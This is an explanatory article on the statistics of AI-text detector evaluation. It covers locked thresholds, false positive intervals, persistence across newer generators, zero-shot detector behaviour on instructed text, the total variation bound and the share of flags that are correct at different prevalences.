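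Choosing the cutoff on the same data used to test it also makes p-values too small. Suppose the best cutoff correctly labels 14 of 20 machine texts and 14 of 20 human ones. Fisher's exact test, which treats the cutoff as fixed in advance, gives a p-value of 0.026. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which accounts for the search over cutoffs, gives 0.081.

### Searching many features

Researchers rarely try only one statistic. If they test 20 independent, worthless statistics at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false discovery (1 − 0.95²⁰) and will average one. With 284 worthless statistics, the expected number is about 14. If the statistics are correlated, as sentence length and punctuation are, the chance of at least one false discovery is usually lower, but the expected number stays the same.

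Choosing the best of many features inflates measured accuracy further, on top of the inflation from choosing the best cutoff. If 20 independent, worthless features are each given their best cutoff and direction on the same 20 human and 20 machine texts, the best feature will have a balanced accuracy of about 72% on average. On new texts, it would average 50%.

One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests at 0.25% each, the chance of any false discovery is about 5%. But the count must include every alternative tried, and many of these never appear in a paper. A researcher who tries three measuring models, two minimum text lengths and three definitions of burstiness has tested 18 signatures, even if they all have the same name. McSharry and his co-authors gave the same warning about seizure statistics.

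Choosing a subset after seeing the results is another form of circular selection. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find that a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, then divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons now seem to become more active after treatment. But some of them were quiet only by chance in the first measurement, so they would have been more active in the second even without treatment. Removing "unusual" human texts from a corpus after looking at their scores can similarly create a difference between human and machine texts.

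### Keeping the choices apart

Researchers can avoid all these biases by making each choice on texts that play no part in the final evaluation:

1. Use an exploration set of human and machine texts to choose the statistic, its direction, the measuring model and the rules for cleaning the texts.
2. Use a separate calibration set of human texts to set the cutoff.
3. Lock the threshold by recording the cutoff, the direction and the software version before scoring any evaluation texts.
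4. Score the evaluation set once, and report both error rates with intervals.

Each author's texts should stay in one set, for the same reason that training and test sets need grouped splits. If the researcher adjusts the cutoff after disappointing results in step 4, the evaluation set has become a second calibration set, and the new cutoff should be evaluated on new texts.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend the same separation for brain data. When data are scarce, they suggest cross-validation, which holds out one part of the data at a time. Each time, the researcher must repeat the whole selection, including the choice of features, without using the held-out texts.

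Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, reviewed the medical literature on diagnostic tests and found that researchers often choose a threshold and evaluate it on the same data. Reviewers who rate the risk of bias often miss the problem because they assume that the researchers set the threshold beforehand. He recommends that researchers state in every study whether they did, justify their choice of threshold, validate it on independent data and report performance at other thresholds too.

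Recent papers on text detection differ in whether they choose the cutoff on separate data. *DWT-Fusion* (2026) fixes the score's direction and cutoff on 30% of the texts and reports accuracy on the other 70%. The main comparison in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) instead sets each detector's cutoff on the test texts, so that it mislabels 5% of the human ones. This fairly compares how well detectors rank texts, but no user could have known those cutoffs in advance. An appendix therefore sets eight detectors' cutoffs on 2,000 human and 2,000 machine development texts before applying them to three benchmarks. *CrisisFake* (2026), which evaluates detectors on disaster-related social media posts, reports both kinds of result separately.

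### Setting the cutoff from ranked human scores

A limit on the false positive rate concerns only human texts, so a researcher can set the cutoff without any machine texts. Unlike a cutoff based on the Youden index, this cutoff doesn't depend on which generators the researcher collected texts from. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) describes a simple rule. The researcher sorts the scores of m human calibration texts and places the cutoff so that exactly k scores lie above it, where k is the target rate times m, rounded down.

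The score of a new human text from the same population is equally likely to fall in any of the m + 1 positions among the m calibration scores. Since k + 1 of those positions are above the cutoff, the average false positive rate on new texts is (k + 1)/(m + 1). With 100 calibration texts and a target of 1%, one score can lie above the cutoff (k = 1), so the average rate is 2/101, or about 2%. With 1,000 texts and the same target, it is about 1.1%.

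A researcher can remove this small excess by choosing k so that (k + 1)/(m + 1) equals the target. For example, with 199 human texts and a target of 2%, three scores may lie above the cutoff, since 4/200 is 2%. If the five highest scores are 0.97, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.80, the cutoff is 0.83, and the detector flags any text that scores higher.

The rate is then correct on average, but for a particular cutoff it can still be far from the target. The next table shows the typical gap when the target is 1%.

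| Human calibration texts | Scores allowed above the cutoff | Range that contains the true false positive rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 9 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

*IdeaLens* (2026) deals with this uncertainty by setting a cutoff only when the target false positive rate would produce at least 25 expected false positives among the calibration texts. Its 80,000 human documents, 10,000 in each of eight formats, therefore support a target as low as 0.03% overall but no lower than 0.25% within a single format.

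All of this assumes that the calibration texts resemble the texts the detector will later score. A difference in length alone can break that assumption. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set cutoffs for a 5% false positive rate on 200-token texts, then applied them to 10-token texts. The detector Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of the short human texts, while a simple likelihood score flagged 1%. Setting a separate cutoff for each length brought the average rate back to 5.0% in every case, but on individual splits of the data, the likelihood score's rate at 10 tokens ranged from about 3.6% to 6.7%.

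A stricter cutoff also misses more machine texts, and the loss varies by generator. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* reports a Kazakh evaluation of a detector trained for the study, using 391 human passages that were not in its training data. The detector wrongly flagged 9.5% of them at the default cutoff of 0.5, and 1.3% after the cutoff was calibrated on unseen human texts. The share of machine passages it caught fell from 99.3% to 95.6% for familiar generators, and from 77.8% to 33.3% for KazLLM, a Kazakh model that was not in its training data.

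Cutoffs at such low rates can be fragile for another reason. The Kazakh detector scored most machine passages and a few human ones just below 1, so a tiny shift in the cutoff could greatly change the result. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point caught between 89.3% and 99.8% of the familiar machine text at the calibrated cutoff. When the training data was augmented with different scripts, the range was 32.4% to 99.7%.

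### Intervals for small error rates

Once the threshold is locked, the evaluation estimates each error rate, and confirming that a rate is small takes a large sample. If a detector has a true false positive rate p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent human texts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n. So if a detector wrongly flags none of 600 human texts, its true rate could still be 0.5%, or 50 of every 10,000 human essays. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 human texts without an error.

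The usual margin-of-error formula, based on a bell curve, fails here because it gives a margin of zero when there are no errors. An exact binomial calculation gives the following upper limits.

| False positives among 600 human texts | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

A researcher who wants to show with 600 texts that the false positive rate is below 1% can therefore afford only one error.

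Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, which puts the upper limit on their false positive rates at about 0.6%. But the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each, and Epoch AI notes that they are not fully independent. If a detector always gave the same result for all five of an author's passages, the test would amount to 99 independent texts, and the upper limit would be 3%. The real limit is probably in between.

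The third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19 passages, or 3.8%. Sixteen were among the 165 fiction passages, a rate of 9.7%, and only 3 were among the 330 blog and scientific passages. An overall rate can hide a group of writers for whom the detector works much worse.

### Four detectors at a capped false positive rate

Detectors use different scales, so the same cutoff can be strict for one and lenient for another. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared detectors by setting a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate a user will accept. They then adjusted each detector's cutoff to meet the cap and counted the machine texts the detector missed.

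Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with a similar average length in each category. They tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an open-source RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output.

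| Detector | Human texts flagged at a cutoff of 0.5 | Machine texts missed with a 0.5% cap | Machine texts missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 95.0% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The ranges cover the four generators. Pangram's result shows that a detector can have very low rates of both false positives and false negatives on the output of recent models. The caps also make the comparison fairer. Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4 at a cutoff of 0.5 but only 13.7% with a 1% cap, because 0.5 was a very strict cutoff on its scale.

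GPTZero's 100% miss rate under the 0.5% cap on false positives comes from how its scores are distributed. It wrongly flagged 14 human texts (0.71%) at every cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9, so those texts probably scored at or near the maximum. No cutoff could exclude enough of them to meet the cap without also excluding nearly all the machine texts. With a 1% cap, GPTZero did better than Originality.ai on three of the four generators.

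Jabarian and Imas deliberately set the cutoffs on the same texts they used to report the results, to show each detector at its best. This makes their evaluation circular. Where they capped the false positive rate, the effect is probably modest. A 1% cap lets 20 of the 1,992 human texts lie above the cutoff, and the true false positive rate would typically be between 0.6% and 1.6%. The bias may be larger where they instead chose the cutoff with the highest Youden index separately for each kind of text. Pangram's chosen cutoff was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, so a user would need to know which cutoff suits each kind of text. But Pangram's main result doesn't depend on this tuning. At the untuned cutoff of 0.5, it flagged no human texts and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine ones.

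The strictest cap, 0.01%, is too low for the sample because it corresponds to a fifth of one human text. The detectors that flagged anything at that setting flagged one text, or 0.05%. Even with no false positives among 1,992 texts, the upper limit on the true false positive rate would be 0.15%. The results for passages under 50 words are similarly uncertain. Pangram missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but that figure and the others in the same category are consistent with a sample of only nine texts. Two misses out of nine are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 60%.

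The corpus has other limitations. Novels make up half of it, and Jabarian and Imas mention that some of the old ones contain no full stops, a formatting difference that could make those passages easy to recognise as human. All the machine texts came from one prompt template. The human texts came from public collections, which the companies could have used to train their detectors. Jabarian and Imas expect the results to change as models, detectors and tools for disguising machine text improve, and they recommend regular public audits so that users can reset their thresholds.

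## Testing whether the difference persists across generators and over time

A locked threshold gives trustworthy error rates for texts like those in the evaluation set. But companies release new generators every few months, which is why Jabarian and Imas recommended regular audits. To claim that a difference persists, a researcher has to test it on generators, prompts and people that played no part in finding it:

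1. Lock the statistic, its direction, the measuring model, the cleaning rules and the threshold, and publish them with a date.
2. Collect outputs from generators that companies release after that date, using new prompts.
3. Collect new human texts from writers and sources not used before.
4. Score everything once and adjust nothing.
5. Report the AUROC in the locked direction, and both error rates at the locked threshold, for each generator separately.

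Later generators are a harder test than a held-out model family from the same period, because models from the same period tend to share training methods. It also helps to change one factor at a time, because this shows which change caused a drop in accuracy. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) trains each detector on one prompt, one model and one dataset, then varies only the prompt (six in total), only the model (seven) or only the dataset (four).

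To see what the locked threshold adds, suppose human scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the researcher locks the threshold at 2.33. All the other groups have the same standard deviation.

| Texts | Average score | AUROC against the original human texts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human texts | 0 | – | 1% |
| Original generator | 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
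| Later generator | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| New human texts | 0.5 | – | 3.4% |

The difference has kept its direction, and the AUROC is still a respectable 0.86, but the detector now catches a fifth of the machine texts and wrongly flags more than three times as many human texts as before. The later generator's AUROC against the new human texts is only 0.76. Whether this counts as persistence depends on the smallest difference the researcher said at the start would be useful.

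Tests of this kind often use new machine texts but no new human ones. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested trained classifiers on text from models released after the training data was complete, and the share of machine texts they missed varied widely by model. Because the test included no new human texts, it cannot show whether false positives changed too. Kirichenko's review cites a test of seven detectors in which the true positive rate, at a 1% false positive rate, fell as low as zero on unfamiliar subjects and generators.

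### A detector that works because someone retrains it

A detector can be highly accurate without any lasting signature if its developer keeps adding new models to the training data. *SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) measured 97 features of punctuation, spacing and formatting in texts from 17 generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. Its classifier had a mean AUROC of 0.983, but it had been trained on 470 outputs from each of the 17 generators. This is good evidence that each generator has characteristic typographic patterns and that a developer can learn a new generator's patterns from a few hundred samples. It does not show how well the classifier would do on a generator absent from its training data.

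Another of their experiments comes closer to testing persistence. They deleted all spaces and line breaks, trained a separate classifier on each generator, and ran each one on the other 16.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Later flagship models | 0.848–0.972 |
| GPT-4o mini | Models from before 2024 | 0.593–0.682 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.969 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OPT-IML 1.3B, the oldest model | 0.301 |

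The GPT-4o mini classifier would have worked well for two years after being locked in 2024. The 0.301 means that the features that mark Claude Sonnet 4 as a machine were more common in human posts than in the output of OPT-IML. So these features identify the chat assistants of roughly 2024 to 2026, not machine text in general. Zhang and colleagues think that companies' training methods have converged on a shared formatting style, and they expect to need periodic retraining when those methods change. Their human posts came from the same four collections throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's typography has also changed.

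Transfer between one company's models calls for similar caution. Hao found that detectors trained on essays from some OpenAI models worked well on essays from others, and vice versa. He took this as a sign that those models write alike.

A researcher can test whether a signature persists by keeping one frozen and one retrained copy of a detector and running both on each new generator. If only the retrained copy keeps working, the developer is finding a new difference each time. The strong commercial results described earlier could reflect either a persistent signature or regular retraining, since the companies keep updating their products.

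### Why zero-shot detectors weakened on instructed text

Zero-shot detectors use probabilities from existing language models and need no labelled examples, so retraining cannot account for their performance. If their statistic reflects something general about how machines write, they should work unchanged on new generators. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* that several of the best zero-shot detectors lost most of their power when the generator was following an instruction.

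The researchers had the model OLMo 3.1 32B continue the first 30 tokens of a human text in two ways. In one, the model carried on directly from the opening. In the other, the opening came inside an instruction to continue the text for about 150 words. They cut each human and machine pair to the same length. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used zero-shot detector, had an average AUROC of 0.715 on the plain continuations and 0.515 on the instructed ones.

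Fast-DetectGPT compares the surprisal of the words in a text with the average surprisal of the words a language model would have expected in the same places. This second quantity is a cross-entropy when one model proposes the words and another scores them. Leaving out a scaling factor that hardly matters, the score per token is

cross-entropy − surprisal.

Machine text tends to score higher because a generator mostly picks words that are also likely under another model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human text has a cross-entropy of 2.9 bits and a surprisal of 2.8, so its score, the difference between them, is 0.1. A plain machine continuation has 3.0 and 2.4, for a score of 0.6. If the instruction lowers the machine text's cross-entropy to 2.6 and leaves its surprisal at 2.4, its score falls to 0.2, close to the human score.

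Wang, Rushing and colleagues found that surprisal fell on instructed text in most of their datasets but rose for stories. Average surprisal is the cross-entropy between two models, which equals the first model's entropy plus a term for how much the two disagree. Where surprisal fell, the first model was more certain on some datasets, and the two models agreed more closely on others. Binoculars and DNA-DetectLLM, which use ratios of similar quantities, weakened for the same reasons.

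Another family of detectors regenerates part of the text and checks how well the new version matches the original. These detectors don't have the user's instruction, so the regenerated text diverges from it. Adding regenerated samples to one detector, LastDE, cut its average AUROC from 0.762 to 0.464.

The next table gives average AUROCs for instructed text from five models on seven datasets. The measuring models, which the paper calls evaluators, were small versions of Qwen3.5.

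| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DNA-GPT (regenerates text) | 0.445 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.588 |
| DNA-DetectLLM | 0.594 |
| Binoculars | 0.599 |
| Average entropy alone | 0.812 |
| The paper's own statistic | 0.871 |

The choice of evaluator matters about as much as the instruction did, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an older detector has stopped working. On instructed text from OLMo 3.1 32B, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.515 with the Qwen evaluators and 0.825 with Falcon 7B, the oldest evaluator in the comparison. Binoculars went from 0.521 to 0.827. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B as evaluators, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.950 on text that models had also written in response to prompts. On OLMo 3 7B, which both papers tested, it scored 0.901 in their paper and 0.420 in the other. The texts and prompts differ too, so the evaluator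 may not explain the whole gap. A claim that a zero-shot detector still works on newer models has to name the evaluator, since changing the evaluator counts as changing the detector.

### Do machines fluctuate more or less than people?

Wang, Rushing and colleagues propose a statistic that measures peaks in entropy, the evaluator's uncertainty about the next word before seeing it. They suggest that people spread information evenly so that readers can follow, while a language model alternates between predictable stretches and a few "forking" words that determine where the text goes next. Machine text should therefore have sharper peaks relative to its average entropy.

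A peak is a position with higher entropy than both its neighbours. To find its prominence, the program searches left until it reaches a higher value or the start of the text, and records the lowest value on the way. It does the same to the right. The prominence is the peak's entropy minus the higher of these two low values. The raw peak score is the sum of all prominences divided by the number of tokens, and the relative score is the raw score divided by the average entropy.

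| | Entropy at five successive positions (bits) | Average entropy | Raw score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 3, 6, 2, 5, 3 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Text B | 1, 4, 0, 3, 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.56 |

In text A, the peak of 6 has low points of 3 and 2 on either side, so its prominence is 3. The peak of 5 has low points of 2 and 3, so its prominence is 2, and (3 + 2)/5 = 1.0. Text B is text A with 2 bits subtracted everywhere, so it rises and falls by the same amounts, but its relative score is twice as high.

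The relative score can separate two groups that differ only in average entropy. The results suggest that average entropy accounts for much of the score's performance, since it had an AUROC of 0.812 alone, while the raw peak score had 0.597. The relative score had 0.871, so the peaks probably add something, but the gain over average entropy is 0.059. A proper test of what the peaks add would use average entropy as the baseline and hold out whole generators.

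*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, the 2025 paper that introduced the detector DivEye, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, using GPT-2 to calculate surprisal, and found that surprisal varied more within the human essays. The paper argues that people make spontaneous, unexpected choices, while models favor likely words and produce unnaturally flat text.

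The two papers measure different things, entropy and surprisal, and one can be low where the other is high. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 99% and ten others 0.1% each. The entropy is only 0.11 bits, but if the writer picks one of the ten, the surprisal is about 10 bits. An odd word choice in a predictable place therefore causes a spike in surprisal but not in entropy at that position.

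Dividing the standard deviation by the average can also be enough to reverse the direction of the difference. Suppose human surprisal has an average of 4 bits and a standard deviation of 3 bits, while machine surprisal has an average of 2.5 bits and a standard deviation of 2.2 bits. Human text has the larger standard deviation, but machine text has the larger ratio of standard deviation to average, 0.88 compared with 0.75.

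Wang, Rushing and colleagues' results contain such a reversal. For answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the raw peak score had an AUROC of 0.461, so the human answers fluctuated slightly more. On the same answers with the same evaluator, the relative score had an AUROC of 0.974, so the machine answers scored higher. When the generator served as the evaluator, the average AUROC over all datasets was 0.404 for the raw score and 0.727 for the relative score. Normalisation alone can therefore produce a conflict of this kind, but it may not fully explain the one with DivEye, because the generators and evaluators also differed. Computing all four versions (surprisal and entropy, each raw and divided by its average) on the same texts with the same evaluator would show whether it does.

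Both papers rely on the uniform information density hypothesis, which holds that speakers try to convey information at a steady rate. Wang, Rushing and colleagues infer that human text is smooth, while the DivEye paper infers that machines follow the principle too strictly and that human text is bursty. Since the theory can predict either result, it lends little support to either. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* gives a more specific description, in which machine text jumps from predictable words to very surprising ones more often than human text does and then returns to predictable words faster. That is closer to the forking-word picture, and the paper's evaluator, GPT-2 Large, is related to the one DivEye used.

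The relative score differed in the same direction on all five generators, with AUROCs from 0.837 to 0.897. The AUROC was much lower on short biomedical answers of about 33 tokens (0.563), and it fell to 0.602 with Falcon 7B as the evaluator. Of the nine evaluators the researchers tried on OLMo 3.1 32B, the main one, Qwen3.5 2B, gave the highest result. Nobody has yet run the locked version on models released after the paper.

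### Matching word frequencies, different phrases

Two reports on word frequencies seem to conflict as well. Wang, Xu and Ren (2024), in *LLM-Generated Natural Language Meets Scaling Laws*, compared GPT-3.5 text with human text on eight statistical regularities. One was Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is proportional to its rank raised to some exponent. If the exponent is −1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. On one dataset the exponent was −0.794 for GPT-3.5 and −0.776 for people. Most of the other exponents were similarly close, and they concluded that machine text closely matches human language.

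*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* compared the frequencies of words and phrases in 8 million tokens of machine text and 8 million of human text. The frequency curves had a similar shape for single words but diverged for phrases of three and four words. In the human text, 89% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 69% in the machine text. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the machine text.

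These findings are compatible because shuffling all the words of a text leaves its Zipf exponent unchanged, so texts can match on that exponent and still differ in their phrases. One of the eight regularities did show a larger gap: on one dataset, a measure of how many different scaling exponents are needed to describe a text was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.27 for people. All of these results come from pooled text by a single generator, so they don't show how individual texts vary or whether newer models behave the same way.

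The phrase result has weaknesses too. The machine text came from many models answering a set of prompts, and answers to the same prompt will share phrases about its subject. Shared subjects can't explain "one of the most", which fits any subject. The paper's own test also didn't support its proposed cause, because reducing every word to its dictionary form barely changed the gap.

Clark and colleagues found that current frontier models use more rare word sequences than people do. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because that study counts repetition within the machine text, while Clark and colleagues check word sequences against a human collection. A model can coin an odd phrase and then keep using it. Clark and colleagues give the example of "verified red against the original", from a coding session in which Claude Opus 5 used one such phrase four times.

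Findings about the direction of a difference can become outdated, as those on vocabulary show. Early studies described machine text as less varied than human text, but Kendro and colleagues found the opposite for four versions of ChatGPT. Cekini and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites of news articles scored 32% higher on lexical diversity than the originals, on a measure designed to be less sensitive to length. In *Represented but misread* (2026), current models told to imitate a private group chat also used a more varied vocabulary than the students they were compared with. Most of the models that judged those messages treated formal, noun-heavy writing as a sign of a machine, although in this comparison it was a sign of a human. The paper suggests, but could not test, that the judges had learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing.

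El Attar and colleagues found that lexical richness was the most stable group of features, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the difference keeps the same direction. A classifier can keep using a feature that is higher in machine text than in human text for some models and lower for others. El Attar and colleagues also note that their benchmark doesn't include the newest models. The human sample matters too, since Kirichenko's review cites two studies that found opposite differences in lexical diversity with differently composed human groups.

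### The pulse in a deepfake face

Signatures in video can stop working in the same way. Around 2020, researchers proposed looking for a pulse to detect deepfakes, which are videos where software has replaced or animated a person's face. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and a program can recover the rhythm from an ordinary recording. The explanation seemed solid because a synthetic face has no blood.

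Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, found heartbeat signals in recent deepfakes. The rhythm matched that of the person in the driving video, which is the real recording whose movements the fake face copies. The software had evidently copied the tiny changes in colour along with the expressions. A fake face has no blood flow of its own, but this would rule out a pulse only if the pulse could not come from anywhere else. A locked detector that accepts any face with a pulse would therefore accept these fakes. Seibold and colleagues suggested that the way blood flow varies across the face might still separate real videos from fake ones. This new signature would need its own test on later deepfakes.

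*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracked detectors on still images from 2023 to 2025 in six-month steps. Accuracy fell mainly because the detectors caught a declining share of AI images, and less because of any rise in false alarms on authentic ones. Detectors usually decay this way when generators change and human-made content stays about the same. Over the whole period, the best purpose-built detector was 62.4% accurate, and the best general-purpose model that can interpret images was 69.9% accurate.

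### How well any detector could do

Some researchers expect detection to eventually become impossible, on the basis of a bound that Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2023. The bound uses the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine texts. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

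A detector that labels some set of texts as machine-made has a true positive rate equal to the machine probability of that set, and a false positive rate equal to its human probability. The two rates can therefore differ by at most TV. On a ROC plot, the curve can't rise above the line "false positive rate + TV", or above 1. The area under that ceiling gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

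Suppose texts come in three kinds, A, B and C. People write them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a machine writes them with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Kind C is the only one the machine writes more often than people do, by 20 percentage points, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best possible detector ranks C above B above A and has an AUROC of 0.63, so the limit isn't always reachable.

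| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

By the same formula, a true AUROC of 0.98 requires a TV of at least 0.8, so results like SurfacePrint's mean that human and machine texts of those kinds are still far apart. A small TV would limit how well any detector could perform, but whether TV will become small depends on how companies train models.

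Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector has more than one text. Their example is judging whether a Twitter account is a bot from everything it has posted. With n independent texts from the same source, the TV for the whole set approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, and the number of texts needed for reliable detection is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that longer texts help in a similar way and that versions of the result exist for samples that are not independent.

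The figures below assume that a score differs by half a standard deviation between human and machine texts and that the detector averages it over several texts.

| Independent texts | TV between the averages | Highest possible AUROC | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

But this treats human writing as a single distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the distribution varies from person to person, and that the detector doesn't know any given individual's. Suppose an honest student's texts score, on average, half a standard deviation above other people's, the same as the machine's average. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of typical students, the detector flags this student 3.4% of the time from one text and 89% of the time from 50. More samples make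 it clearer that the student differs from the average person, but they don't make the student easier to tell apart from a machine.

### Why a gap may last, and why it may close

In pretraining, a model learns to predict mostly human text, which pushes its distribution towards the human one. Companies then train it further for other purposes, which seems to push it away again. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the average typographic AUROC was 0.771 for five base models and 0.917 for their instruction-tuned versions. The increase was largest for OLMo 3 7B, from 0.709 to 0.958, and absent for the older Llama 2 7B. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base and post-trained models the same human-written openings to continue. Detectors flagged the post-trained models' continuations more often, and those continuations had less in common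 with a large collection of existing text.

Clark and colleagues tested a possible mechanism. Rewards for correct answers in mathematics and coding don't depend on how easy the wording is for people to follow, and limits on length favour compressed wording. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model learned to use the shorter of two equivalent constructions more often, for instance by leaving out an optional "that". When training did not limit how far the model could drift from its original behaviour, it used the shorter form almost every time. The tendency also appeared in some constructions that were not in the training data. In the OLMo family, too, hard-to-read features such as rare word sequences became more common from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model.

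If companies go on training models for goals other than sounding human, some gap will probably remain, but any particular signature may not. The features that differ depend on those goals and can change with the next release. Claude Opus 5.5 was lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of such features, but clearly so in only eight. Later editing of machine text by a person or software also tends to weaken a signature.

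Human writing changes too. The analysis of 880,000 texts mentioned earlier found writing styles becoming more alike under the influence of language models, which would raise false positives at a locked threshold even if every generator stayed the same. Kirichenko's review cites evidence that authors also adapt to known markers, such as published lists of telltale words, so he avoided relying on word lists alone in choosing his features.

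A persistence test needs two human samples. One should consist of texts written before late 2022 and stay the same in every round, so that changes in the generators show up clearly. The other should be collected anew each round from people writing under supervision, as in an exam room, because researchers can't be sure of the origin of any other recent writing.

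## From an error rate to a judgement about one text

Researchers measure error rates on texts whose origin they already know, but a teacher or editor with a flagged text wants to know how likely it is that a machine wrote it. That probability depends on the error rates and on the prevalence, the share of machine-made texts among all those the detector checks.

### The share of flags that are correct

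Suppose a school runs 10,000 essays through a detector with a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and 5% of the essays are machine-made. The detector flags 475 of the 500 machine essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so 475 of its 570 flags, or 83%, are correct. For any prevalence p,

share of flags that are correct = (p × TPR) / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

| Prevalence | False positive rate | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are correct |
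|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 5% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The bottom two rows are examples from Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, and they describe the same detector used on two different populations.

Schnell also asks what a result such as "98% AI-generated" means. It could be a raw score on a percentage scale, or the share of sentences that look machine-made. It can be the probability that a machine wrote the text only if the software assumes a prevalence of machine-written text, which may be very different in a classroom than in a test collection. deBoer notes in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that many people mistake Pangram's "100% AI" for 100% confidence.

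The likelihood ratio gives the same results with less arithmetic. It is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, or how many times more often the detector flags a machine text than a human one. Multiplying the odds that a text is machine-written by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. At a prevalence of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19. A true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% give a ratio of 95, so the odds become 95 to 19, or 5 to 1, which is the 83% in the table. Raising the false positive rate to 5% cuts the ratio to 19 and makes the odds even. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a ratio of 95 brings them to 95 to 99, or 49%.

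Small differences in a low false positive rate therefore greatly change the share of flags that are correct. Pangram claims a rate of 1 in 10,000 for its detector. With a true positive rate of 95%, that would make the likelihood ratio 9,500, and 99% of flags would be correct even at a prevalence of 1%. Epoch AI's test could only show that the rate was below about 0.6%. At 0.6%, with the same true positive rate and prevalence, 62% of flags would be correct.

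A flag also covers every score above the threshold, and a text that barely crosses it provides weaker evidence than the flag's overall likelihood ratio suggests. In the earlier example of a locked threshold, the detector flagged 75% of the original generator's texts, whose scores averaged 3, and 1% of the human texts, whose scores averaged 0, for a likelihood ratio of 75. For a text at the threshold of 2.33, the ratio is the height of the machine curve divided by the height of the human curve at that point, which is only 12. If 5% of texts are machine-made, 80% of flags are correct, but a text at the threshold has a 39% chance of being machine-made.

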